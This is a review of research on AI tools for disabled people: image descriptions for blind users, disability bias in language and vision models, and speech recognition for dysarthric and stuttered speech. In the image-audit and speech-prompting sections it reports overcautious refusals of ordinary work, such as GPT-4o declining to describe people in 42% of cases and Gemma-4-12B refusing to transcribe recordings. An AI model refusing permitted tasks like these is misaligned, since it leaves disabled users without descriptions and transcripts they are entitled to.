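The text around a picture on a webpage often indicates the picture's purpose. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024) built a browser extension that passed this context to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*.

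Simply pasting in the page did not work, because GPT-4V tended to repeat or summarise the text instead of describing the picture. The extension therefore gave each passage a relevance score:

score = 0.55 · proximity + 0.10 · layout + 0.35 · similarity

Proximity measures how near the passage is to the picture. The layout score is slightly higher for text beside the picture than for text above or below it, and similarity is CLIP's measure of how well the passage matches the image. GPT-4V then picked out words that referred to something visible, such as "Rose Garden" for flowers in the background, and used them in its description.

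On a page selling a sofa, the ordinary description covered the whole room, including the rug and curtains, and called the upholstery velvet-like. The description with context focused on the sofa and identified the fabric as chenille. Ten of 12 blind participants preferred the second description. The other two liked hearing about the room because it helped them judge how the sofa would fit with other furniture.

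For six pictures the researchers chose, participants preferred the description with context 76% of the time. With context, average quality ratings rose from 3.48 to 4.13 out of 5, an effect size of about 0.7. Relevance ratings rose less, from 3.79 to 4.09, an effect size of about 0.4. Participants also preferred the description with context for 16 of 24 pictures they chose themselves, though in this case they knew which description was which.

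Context could also make a description harder to understand. One description of a picture of the singer Billie Eilish used the phrase "Grammy trophies", and the other used "gold gramophone trophies". Two participants did not know what a Grammy looked like and wanted the two descriptions combined.

A more serious risk is misplaced trust. One participant trusted a description more because it included details he had already read on the webpage. The model had copied those details from the page, so the match was not independent evidence that the picture showed them. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel found no increase in errors when the model was given context from the webpage for their 24 test images, but they warn that any errors taken from the page may be more believable.

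### Questions that other blind people have asked

A photograph taken in a kitchen has no surrounding webpage to provide context. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles, 2025) instead used prompts containing questions that blind people had asked about similar photographs, so its method still uses data from the target group.

The data came from VizWiz-LF, a set of 600 photographs with questions from blind users. The researchers removed unsuitable questions, which left 491 photographs to search and 92 for testing. An embedding model turned each of the 491 into a list of numbers, which the system stored. The system does the same for a new photograph, then finds the four stored photographs whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to the new one, the measure CLIP uses to match pictures with labels.

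The system then prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro with the new photograph and the questions about those four photographs, but not the four photographs themselves or the answers. The prompt includes instructions to use the questions as a guide to what matters to users, and to ignore them if they conflict with the new photograph.

For example, one test photograph showed a food product, and the person who took it had asked how much sodium the product contained. Gemini was not given that question, but when its prompt included the retrieved questions, it mentioned that no nutritional information was visible. The user still wouldn't learn the amount of sodium, but would know to photograph another side of the packet.

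Descriptions contained the answer to the hidden question for 76.1% of the test photographs with retrieval and 63.0% without it. Human labelers preferred the description with retrieval in 54.3% of cases and the one without it in 20.7%, and had no preference in the rest. Both prompts included a statement that Gemini was assisting a blind person and an instruction to put first what the user most likely needed. Stating that the reader is blind therefore can't alone explain the improvement, although it was a possible explanation for the gains on school diagrams.

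Some numbers in the paper are inconsistent. According to the introduction, only the retrieval version answered the question in 17.4% of cases, and labelers preferred it in 53.26%, but the tables give 15.2% and 54.3%. The detailed counts also differ from the totals by one. These discrepancies amount to one or two photographs. If the totals and the count of 21 photographs on which both versions failed are correct, the retrieval version answered the question for 13 photographs where the other version failed, and failed on one where the other version succeeded. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 tests.

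A bigger reason for caution is that the researchers did the labeling themselves, and they don't report hiding which prompt had produced each description while they labeled. No blind person judged whether the retrieved version was more useful or took less time to hear.

The test also had no fine-tuned model for comparison, so it can't show whether training on the same 491 questions would have worked better. The researchers didn't try four questions about unrelated photographs either. Blind users' questions often concern labels, dates and product names, so even a random selection might have prompted Gemini to describe useful details. If so, a fixed list of common questions would provide much of the benefit, and the database would be unnecessary.

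### What a prompt can and cannot restore

A prompt can state the purpose of a photograph, based on the user's own words or a good guess from other people's questions. It can also include names and technical terms from the surrounding page. Group-specific training could teach a model which purposes are common, but not which one a particular user has today.

The same is partly true of length and format. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), a small panel of blind and low-vision people strongly preferred descriptions of street scenes that gave a brief overview before the details, so developers could reasonably put that order in the default prompt. The panel had mixed views on how much detail to include. Participants in *Say It My Way* valued long descriptions of an unfamiliar place and short answers when they were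 in a hurry. A model that had learned the average preferred length would suit neither situation, whereas users can change an instruction or a saved setting as their needs change.

A prompt is much less able to correct what the model misreads. One of the 92 test photographs showed a temperature setting of 75 degrees. Gemini addressed the right subject both times, but gave the setting as 77 degrees with the retrieved questions and 73 without them.

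Garg and colleagues found the same limit in their product tests. They prompted all four models for the details that blind users need (product type, brand and variety), but accuracy still fell sharply on flawed photographs. No model could name Sprite when part of the word was outside the frame. Molmo called a carton of O Organics almond milk "Horizon Organic", apparently because it had read the word "organics". Better training might reduce such errors, but these studies did not test whether it would.

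If a photograph shows only the front of a packet, neither prompting nor training can recover the cooking time printed on the back. The user needs to take another photograph. In *Say It My Way*, sending more photographs solved about two-thirds of cases where information was missing or unreadable, but taking them is extra work for the user. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 63% of respondents usually needed two or three photographs, and only six of the 86 felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph was not good enough. One respondent, frustrated by apps that only report that a photograph is bad, wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it".

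## How models respond when a disability is mentioned

The simplest context a disabled user can add to a prompt is their disability. This worked for the participant in *Say It My Way* who explained that she was blind. But the word also triggers whatever the model has learned to associate with blindness. If those associations are poor, mentioning a disability could make the answer worse.

### Missing from the text, or present in the wrong company

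Unlike "liquid level indicator", words such as "autism" and "wheelchair" are common on the web. The trouble with them is the company they keep.

Suppose 1,000 sentences in a training set mention wheelchair users. Of these, 700 are about an accident or a triumph over adversity, and 10 are about somebody's job. A model trained on this text will learn that wheelchair users are rarely at work. More text of the same kind would not change these proportions, so correcting the skew requires different data.

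In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for this skew by inserting different terms for disabilities into otherwise identical sentences and recording how a model's score changed. The models tended to rate sentences as more toxic or more negative when they mentioned a disability. The researchers also examined online comments about mental illness and found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction came up disproportionately often. A model trained on such comments could easily learn to treat any mention of mental illness as negative.

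Skewed answers about disability can also be flattering. Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability (2023, *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."*). Participants rarely found its answers blatantly offensive, but they objected to subtler stereotypes such as "inspiration porn", which presents disabled people mainly as a source of inspiration for everyone else. Many blamed the training data and suggested adding material that portrays disability positively.

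Newer studies mostly examine what models write, so they can show that the output is skewed but not where the skew came from.

### Posts by disabled people and posts by models

In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B) to imagine being a disabled person and write social media posts. The prompts combined six descriptions (blind, deaf, autistic, depressed, with cerebral palsy, or just "with a disability") with six subjects, such as the day's activities. Each model wrote 360 posts, which the researchers compared with about 1,250 Reddit posts by people who said they were disabled.

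VADER, a program that scores sentiment from the words in a text, rated at least 96% of each model's posts as positive and 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. A classifier found signs of depression in 47% of the Reddit posts, 4% of Gemini's posts, one Mixtral post and no GPT-4o mini posts, although a sixth of the models' posts were supposed to come from someone with depression.

The vocabulary differed just as much. "Journey", "inclusion" and "grateful" were typical of the models, while "job", "pain", "doctor" and "money" were typical of Reddit. The models' posts tended to move from a challenge to personal growth and then acceptance. Gemini's autistic character credited autism for their unique talents, whereas an autistic Reddit user described always being close to a meltdown.

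This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. People often post on a forum like r/depression because something has gone wrong, while the prompts called for an introduction. Neither set of posts is a fair sample of disabled people's lives.

Bombieri and colleagues also had the models write as "a person", with no disability mentioned. Those posts were almost all positive too, so these models seem to write positively in general. Posts written as a person with a disability were more about inclusion, strength and victory, and less about careers, festivals and dinner. They also used slightly more words for sadness and fewer for joy. Part of this difference comes from the prompts, since one in six of the disability prompts asked for experiences related to the disability.

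The Reddit posts came from public forums, and the models may well have trained on similar honest accounts of disability, so a lack of such accounts online may not explain the models' optimism. It could instead come from later training meant to make models polite and inoffensive. *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about disability more positively than earlier models, which Bombieri and colleagues attribute to efforts to remove bias. If they are right, adding disabled people's own writing to the pretraining data would not be enough, because the later training could suppress its tone.

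The negative associations have not disappeared either. Bombieri and colleagues describe another experiment in which models filled in questionnaires as if they were disabled people. The models' answers described people with less education, lower incomes and lower satisfaction with life.

### The same question with and without a disability

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested 21 models on practical questions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They used GPT-4o to write 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, and checked them by hand. Each question also had nine versions, each naming a different kind of disability. For example, one version of "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" came from a person with speech impairments.

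VADER scored the tone of the answers, and a second program, Regard, scored how favourably they portrayed people. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity on a scale up to 10. For each measure M, the researchers then calculated

Δ = (1/N) · Σ 1( M_neutral − M_disability ≥ 0.05 · M_neutral )

The function 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of question pairs. Δ is therefore the share of pairs in which the disability version scored at least 5% lower. A fall from 8 to 7 counts as much as a fall from 8 to 2. The paper sometimes describes these percentages as if they were the size of the drop, which makes the results sound far worse.

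For the quality grades, Δ ranged from 23% for Phi-3.5-mini to 57% for the smallest Qwen model, with 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. For tone and portrayal, it ranged from 47% to 62%. But even if naming a disability had no effect, random variation between answers would produce a fall in nearly half the pairs on measures this fine-grained. The results for tone are only a little above what chance would produce. VADER also can't distinguish an unkind answer from one that honestly mentions a difficulty.

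The quality grades are better evidence. All 21 models received lower average grades on the disability versions, though the difference was slight for Phi-3.5-mini. Llama 3.1 8B mistakenly suggested wheelchair access to people with visual impairments and screen readers to people with hearing impairments. One answer recommended a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions.

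Such errors can come from gaps in what a model has learned as well as from prejudice. Advising a deaf student on exams takes everything needed to answer the same question with no disability mentioned, plus some knowledge of captions and interpreters. The disability versions are therefore harder, and a model that has learned little about assistive technology will do worse on them even if it is unbiased. The student gets much the same result either way, but the remedy differs, because reducing prejudice doesn't supply missing information about what a screen reader does.

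Panda and colleagues tried supplying that knowledge in the prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B a list of assistive technologies for vision, hearing and speech impairments, and repeated the questions about those three groups. With two models and six subject areas, each group had 12 average grades to compare.

| Disability named | Grades that rose | Grades that fell | Average change (out of 10) |
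|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 9 | 1 | +0.18 |
| Hearing | 5 | 5 | +0.05 |
| Vision | 1 | 8 | −0.04 |

(These counts come from the published grades, but the paper's text gives 8 rises for speech and 7 for hearing.) The list helped most with speech, where the original answers were weakest. Ministral's grade for technology questions about speech rose from 7.05 to 7.69. For vision, the original answers already averaged nearly 8, and the list mostly made them worse. These changes are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if the prompt was supplying knowledge the models lacked.

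### Which disabilities general advice leaves out

People also ask models about accessibility without naming a disability. A hospital manager, for example, might ask how to make the building more accessible and follow the advice. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions like this. They used GPT-4.1 to check which of the nine kinds of disability in *AccessEval* each answer covered, and to rate the detail on each from 0 to 3.

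The average answer from GPT-4.1, the best model, covered between five and six of the nine kinds of disability (64%). The average answer from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the worst, covered about four (44%). The models tended to miss similar kinds. Qwen2.5-32B mentioned speech impairments more often than any other model, but in only 34% of its answers.

| Kind of disability | Share of GPT-4.1's general answers that covered it (%) | Share of *AccessEval* pairs with a lower quality grade (%) |
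|---|---|---|
| Vision | 91 | 37 |
| Mobility | 89 | 42 |
| Hearing | 80 | 42 |
| Learning | 69 | 37 |
| Neurological | 66 | 43 |
| Sensory and cognitive | 63 | 36 |
| Mental health | 51 | 37 |
| Genetic and developmental | 40 | 41 |
| Speech | 26 | 48 |

A model may have information about a condition but not mention the condition unless asked. GPT-4.1 mentioned genetic and developmental conditions such as Down syndrome in only 40% of its general answers, yet naming them in a question lowered the grade about as often as naming a mobility impairment did. Speech comes last in both columns, which suggests that models have less information about it or at least retrieve it less readily, but this explanation fits the rest of the table poorly.

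Detailed advice was even rarer. GPT-4.1 earned the top rating for detail in 34% of its answers for vision and 29% for mobility. No model earned it for genetic and developmental conditions. The test made detail difficult by limiting each answer to 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. An answer that treated all nine kinds equally would have had about 40 words for each.

Dash and colleagues then gave four mid-sized models an instruction that listed all nine kinds and asked for practical advice on each where relevant. Coverage rose surprisingly little, by 0.032 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half of one extra kind per answer. The word limit may have prevented a larger increase, or the models may have omitted some kinds as irrelevant, as the instruction allowed.

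Full coverage isn't always desirable, either. The score is based on the assumption that all nine kinds matter for every question, but an answer that briefly mentions all nine may help a hospital manager less than one that explains four properly.

### An audit of image descriptions

The problem is more acute when models describe people in pictures, because a disability mentioned in the prompt may not be visible. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) tested 15 models on 200 realistic but artificial images of people at work and in everyday life. For each image, the models received one neutral request to describe the person and nine requests to describe them "considering they may have" a particular kind of disability. Each model produced 2,000 descriptions, which gave 1,800 pairs of neutral and disability-prompted descriptions to compare.

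One image showed a young woman reading in a library. Grok-4's neutral description was 94 words long and covered her hair, glasses and sweater, the books and the quiet setting. When the prompt mentioned mental health and behavioural disorders, the answer grew to 929 words. It presented her concentration as a possible sign of anxiety, the dim light and her being alone as possible signs of depression, and the neat stack of books as possibly compulsive. It also included a disclaimer that none of this was a diagnosis.

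Qwen2.5-72B compared the two descriptions in each pair and flagged refusals, pitying language, stereotypes of struggle or inspiration, and inferences that the neutral description did not support. On average, it found unsupported inferences in 44% of the descriptions that followed a disability prompt. These were most common for sensory and cognitive conditions such as autism and ADHD, at 73%. They were least common, at 23%, for genetic and developmental conditions, for which models also refused more often. Open stereotyping and pity were much rarer, and no model exceeded 14% on either.

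The judge worked from text without the images, so it could flag a true detail that the neutral description had left out, such as a pair of headphones. To check its verdicts, two people labelled 120 descriptions, all from prompts about vision impairment. The judge's verdicts on unsupported inferences matched theirs 90% of the time. The paper's abstract describes annotators with lived experience of disability. According to its appendix, however, one had worked with accessibility technologies and the other was a sighted language-technology specialist, so disabled people may not have contributed to these labels.

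The wording of the prompt also invites speculation. A person told to describe a stranger "considering they may have" depression would probably feel obliged to mention depression. Some of the 44% may therefore reflect instruction-following more than bias, although a model that treats a tidy desk as a symptom still does harm.

### An added instruction and preference training

Panda and colleagues next used prompts that still mentioned a disability but added a sentence asking for a factual, neutral description without assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments. The table shows the effect on nine of the models.

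| Model | Unsupported inferences (%) | With the instruction (%) | Refusals (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.28 | 31.94 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Aya Vision 8B, through Cohere's API | 61.56 | 5.28 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.06 | 0.00 | 22.28 | 40.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.94 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.06 | 4.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Grok-4 | 36.78 | 1.28 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
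| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.83 | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| InternVL3-2B | 25.28 | 1.94 | 7.61 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 2.72 | 0.00 | 41.67 | 40.94 |

A one-sentence instruction removed most of the problem. The models could evidently already describe people neutrally, but mentioning a disability had made them less likely to do so. Gemma-3-4B improved by 62 percentage points but still speculated in about a third of its descriptions, so the instruction does not fully solve the problem for every small model.

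GPT-4o's rate of unsupported inferences was low from the start, partly because it refused to describe the person in 42% of cases. A refusal avoids stereotypes but doesn't give the user a description.

The figures for GPT-4o mini with the instruction are doubtful because they are nearly identical to GPT-4o's on every measure and match to the second decimal place on two. Most likely, someone entered GPT-4o's results in both rows. The reported rise in GPT-4o mini's refusals, from 22% to 41%, would be a serious side effect, but it may only reflect this error. GPT-4o's own results barely changed with the instruction. Across the other models, the average rate of unsupported inferences fell from 47% to 7%, and refusals almost disappeared.

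The researchers also tried DPO on InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They had two captions written, one neutral and one disability-aware, for each of 1,045 COCO photographs that showed a single person. When the judge flagged the disability-aware caption, they used it as the rejected answer and the neutral caption as the preferred answer.

Panda and colleagues report that DPO worked better and more consistently than the instruction, and conclude that changing a model's weights is critical for a robust solution. They give no figures for DPO, so we can't tell how much better it was. The instruction had already reduced stereotyping and pity to zero in both InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and cut unsupported inferences to 1.94% and 4.78% respectively. On similar images, DPO could have improved on this by at most two percentage points in the first model and five in the second. Testing Gemma-3-4B would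 have been more informative, since it still had a large problem after prompting.

DPO has a practical advantage because an app's developer doesn't have to remember to include the extra sentence. But based on the published numbers, the case for training over prompting is weak here.

### What this DPO teaches

It also matters what the training pairs reward. The preferred caption is always the one written without any mention of a disability. If training on such pairs succeeded completely, the model would satisfy

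p(y | image, disability) = p(y | image)

where y is the description. In words, mentioning a disability would make no difference to what the model writes.

This goal is sensible for a picture of a stranger, since the woman in the library looks the same whether or not someone suggests that she may have depression. It would be less sensible if the picture showed a white cane or a hearing aid, because a good description might mention it. However, the audit introduced disabilities only through the prompt.

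When the disability is the user's own, satisfying the same equation can be a failure, because the answer may need to depend on the disability. A blind person who asks for a description needs to hear where things are, and a deaf traveller who asks how to change a booking needs an option other than a phone call. The DPO pairs contain no examples of answers like these, and no data that disabled people wrote, chose or rated. A language model selected the captions to reject, and the preferred ones came from a neutral prompt.

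It is unknown whether the training would carry over from descriptions of strangers to users' own requests. A model might learn only to stop guessing about people in photographs, or it might learn to ignore disability wherever it comes up. Researchers could find out by giving the trained models the *AccessEval* questions. If a model's answer to the deaf traveller no longer mentioned text chat, the model would count as less prejudiced under the audit's measure but would be less useful.

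### Should a user mention the disability?

Naming a disability in a prompt can therefore give the model context it needs but also lower the quality of the answer. The judge in *AccessEval* graded each answer against its own question, so the lower scores don't show that disabled users should avoid mentioning their disability. For example, a general answer about emergency funds might earn an 8, while an answer for someone with a speech impairment earns a 7 because it leaves out a useful service. The second answer may still be better for that person, because the first includes nothing about speech.

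A fairer test would grade both answers by how well they serve the same disabled user. None of the three studies did this. They show that models often handle disability badly when it comes up, but not whether mentioning it helps or hurts the user on balance.

A model's response probably depends on how the user mentions their disability. If a user writes "I'm blind", the model has to infer what they need, and it may rely on stereotypes or assume the wrong assistive technology. A request such as "Tell me where the handle is in relation to my hand" states the need directly and doesn't even reveal the disability. Participants in *Say It My Way* often wrote requests like this. But users have to know what to ask for, and someone who has recently lost their sight may be asking because they don't know which tools exist. In that case, the mention of blindness is the useful part of the prompt, and the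 model has to know how to respond to it.

In other situations, a disability affects a model's output when it shouldn't. Dash and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kamruzzaman and Kim in which language models ranked job candidates lower when their applications disclosed a disability. A candidate can't fix this with a better prompt, because the employer writes the prompt. An instruction to ignore irrelevant disabilities, or training like that in the image audit, would make more sense in a hiring tool than in an assistant that disabled people use themselves.

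The newest models in these studies, such as Grok-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025. Stronger models are probably less likely to recommend screen readers to deaf people, since Panda and colleagues found that factual quality tended to improve with size. Tone and portrayal did not improve with size in the same tests, so there is less reason to expect scale alone to improve them.

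## Recognising atypical speech and sign language

Unlike typed text, a spoken question has to pass through speech recognition before it reaches a model. If the speaker's words are slurred, the recognition system may transcribe "change my train booking" as something else. The model then answers the wrong question, however much information it has about disability.

Speech recognisers learn from recordings paired with transcripts. OpenAI trained the first versions of Whisper, a widely used open model, on 680,000 hours of audio, and the later large-v3 version on about 5 million. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) suspect that little or none of this audio came from people with speech disabilities. Condado has cerebral palsy, and strangers usually can't follow his speech. His family and Lobo, who has known him for more than 25 years,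 can understand him, so his speech must contain patterns that a listener can learn.

Condado has dysarthria, a group of disorders in which damage to the nervous system disrupts control of the muscles used for speaking. Causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Consonants blur, the pitch may be flat and the pace may be unusually slow or fast. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) puts the prevalence of dysarthria at about 170 people in 100,000. Stuttering interrupts speech with repeated sounds or words, stretched sounds, and blocks in which no sound comes out. Training data contains too few recordings of either kind of speech.

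### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) compares a recogniser's output with a correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen light off" and the recogniser outputs "turn the chicken light off now". It has left out "please", replaced "kitchen" and added "now", which makes three errors in six words, or 50%. A recogniser that adds many words can score above 100%, so many researchers cap the rate at 100% for each recording. Character error rate applies the same formula to letters, or to the characters of written Chinese.

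WER gives every error the same weight. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who asked "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", for a WER of 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which kept the meaning but had a WER of 40%.

### Error rates without adaptation

Current recognisers often get fewer than 5% of words wrong on typical speech. In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on TORGO, a public collection of recordings of people with dysarthria. The table shows the word error rate (WER) of four of these services without a prompt.

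| Service | Mild (%) | Moderate (%) | Severe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |

The services transcribed people with mild dysarthria about as accurately as anyone, at least on phrases of three or more words. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini have much stronger language skills than a conventional recogniser, but those skills did not help them guess the missing words. The test covered only eight speakers, including four with severe dysarthria, whose average error rates ranged from 49% to 78%. The TORGO dataset has also been public for years, so some of the models may have trained on it.

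Results from 2026 show little progress without adaptation. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel et al., 2026) compared 25 systems on recordings of people with dysarthria caused by one of four conditions. The best system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 13.4%, barely better than Whisper large-v3's 14.4%.

The same Qwen model transcribes Mandarin well except where the speaker stutters. In *Learning from Real Stuttering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that it got 4.4% of characters wrong outside the stuttered stretches, but transcribed only 21% of those stretches perfectly. Some of these failures may be a matter of style, since many recognisers drop repeated words, which counts as an error if the correct transcript keeps them. Whether to keep them is the speaker's choice. Other errors are harder to excuse.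 In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025), who both stutter, tested Whisper on podcasts with people who stutter and found that repeated sounds led it to invent text more than 20% of the time.

### Training on recordings from the group

Google's Project Euphonia is the oldest of three large collections that have made it possible to train recognisers on atypical speech. By 2021 it held over a million recordings from more than 1,000 people, according to *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021). Of the 100 speakers in that paper's experiments, about 41% had mild impairments, 31% moderate and 21% severe.

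The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP), led by the University of Illinois with several technology companies, shares its recordings with outside researchers. For a public competition at the Interspeech conference in 2025, it released about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. Almost three-quarters of the training audio came from people with Parkinson's, because the project recruited them first.

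People who stutter started the Chinese collection themselves. *Our Collective Voices* (2025) describes how StammerTalk, a grassroots community, worked with researchers to record 50 hours of conversation and voice commands from 72 people. Lu and colleagues used AS-70, the research release of this collection.

The next table shows the results of training on each collection. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained the Euphonia result in *The Universal Personalizer* by training Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200,000 recordings.

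| Recordings | Model | Error before (%) | Error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, competition test | Whisper large-v2 before, Parakeet-TDT-1.1B after | 17.8 | 8.1 |
| SAP, 437 speakers with clinical ratings | Voxtral-Small-24B | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Euphonia | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 17.1 |
| AS-70 (character error rate) | Whisper large-v3 | 21.1 | 5.6 |
| AS-70 (character error rate) | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 12.3 | 3.5 |

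Errors at least halved in every row. The first row compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training, but the others do. In the SAP and Euphonia tests, no speaker appeared in both the training and test recordings, so the models had learned something about dysarthric speech in general, beyond the habits of the people they were trained on.

Larger general datasets are a poor substitute for recordings of atypical speech. Whisper large-v3 was trained on far more audio than large-v2, but in the SAP competition's baseline tests it had a higher word error rate, 22.8% against 17.8%. Having recordings of atypical speech doesn't guarantee better results, since ten of the 22 competing teams failed to beat the unmodified large-v2.

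Gains also differed by condition. The five best teams cut the average WER from 16.9% to 7.4% for speakers with ALS, and from 17.1% to 10.1% for those with Parkinson's disease, although Parkinson's dominated the training data. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the speakers with ALS in the test may have varied less from one another.

The share of stuttered stretches that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B transcribed perfectly rose from 21% to 93%. The gain is so large that the model probably learned the transcription style as well as how to recognise the sounds. The error rate outside the stuttered stretches also fell, from 4.4% to 3.0%, so style probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

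Lu and colleagues then generated synthetic stuttered speech to supplement the real recordings. Synthetic versions of the training recordings worked almost as well on their own, with an error of 3.6% to 3.9%. Training first on a larger synthetic set, then on the real recordings and their synthetic versions together, lowered the error to 3.2%. To check that the benefit didn't come from quantity alone, they also trained the small version of Whisper on duplicated real recordings. Its error was 8.8%, compared with 7.7% when it was trained on real and synthetic speech. The speech generators had learned to reproduce stuttering from AS-70, so the synthetic data could not have been made without recordings of people who stutter.

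### Describing the speaker in the prompt

Some newer models accept written instructions along with the audio, so a clinic could tell the model that the speaker has Parkinson's disease and a breathy, monotone voice. This costs much less than collecting 400 hours of recordings. Moure and colleagues tested both prompting and fine-tuning on the same SAP speakers, which makes their study one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods.

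Ten models were given 11,218 recordings, with prompts that ranged from a plain request for a transcript to a full clinical profile. The profiles either made almost no difference or increased the errors. Only Audio Flamingo 3 appeared to benefit from them, but it had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it, and any structured prompt corrected that.

When given a speaker profile, Voxtral-Small added words, and some models repeated themselves as if imitating the disfluencies described in the profile. Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings with a profile, up from 2.4% without one. It refused 52% of the recordings of short commands to a digital assistant, because it treated them as requests to itself. A different speaker's profile did no worse than the correct one, and unrelated text of the same length did almost as much damage. The models were evidently reacting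 to the extra text rather than to the information about the speaker.

Fine-tuning with LoRA, by contrast, cut Voxtral-Small's WER from 13.9% to 6.7% without any clinical information. Moure and colleagues also trained a version on recordings with profiles. The profiles then no longer did harm, but they gave no significant overall benefit, and a wrong profile still worked as well as the right one.

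Moure and colleagues do see a benefit on the hardest recordings, those where the model trained without profiles got more than 40% of words wrong. On these, the version with profiles did better by 11.7 percentage points. They estimate that using profiles only on difficult recordings could cut overall errors by about 10%. This result calls for caution because they used the first model's errors to identify the difficult recordings. Any second model would tend to do better on recordings chosen because the first did badly on them, just as students who fail one exam tend to do a little better on the next.

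A short instruction can still fix a specific fault. Alsayegh and Masood found that GPT-4o sometimes drifted into another language when it transcribed severely dysarthric speech. Asking for a verbatim English transcript lowered its word error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%. A prompt that explained dysarthria worked about as well as one that didn't mention it, so the request for English probably made the difference. The improvement only brought GPT-4o level with Whisper, which had no prompt. Gemini drifted less, and prompts didn't consistently help it and sometimes made it less accurate on speech with milder dysarthria.

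### Letting the model hear examples

A recording of a speaker contains information that a written profile lacks, such as how they pronounce "t". A few-shot prompt can include several such recordings with correct transcripts.

Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, tested in-context learning with Phi-4 Multimodal on accented English. Twelve examples, about 50 seconds of audio, reduced the word error rate by an average of 19.7%, or 1.2 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from the first six to ten. However, a single example raised the average error rate of non-native speakers in one collection from 6.5% to 10.5%, and Mandarin speakers were still slightly worse off with twelve examples than with none. In another collection, one speaker's error rate fell from 63.9% to 41.0%, which still left the transcripts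 close to useless.

None of these speakers had a speech disorder, but Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar test on dysarthric speech. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with up to 19 examples from each speaker, both with and without training it on other people's recordings. The table gives the WER on Euphonia.

| Training | No examples (%) | 5 examples (%) | 10 examples (%) | 19 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
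| None | 35.8 | 31.7 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Single recordings from Euphonia | 17.1 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 12.6 |
| Mixed training on Euphonia and SAP | 16.3 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 9.5 |

Giving the untrained model nineteen examples lowered its error rate by 9 points, about half as much as training on other speakers did. Combining the two worked far better than either alone. In the mixed training, half of the items were single recordings and the other half came with ten transcribed recordings by the same speaker, so the model could learn how to use such examples. In a separate run, training on only 1,000 items lowered the WER to 22.6% without examples and 14.8% with ten.

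Giving the trained model five examples from the same speaker cut its error from 16.3% to 11.3%, but five from other speakers raised it to 18.8%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model adapts to the individual voice. However, one person's recordings often share a microphone and a room as well, so the model may have adapted partly to those.

Adding examples also did not make up for an unsuitable starting model. On one SAP test set, Gemini without fine-tuning still got 22% of words wrong when given ten examples. Unmodified Whisper large-v2 got about 15% wrong without any examples on a subset of the same speakers' recordings. Someone choosing a system for dysarthric speech would have gained more by switching models than by adding examples.

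### Word lists and corrected transcripts

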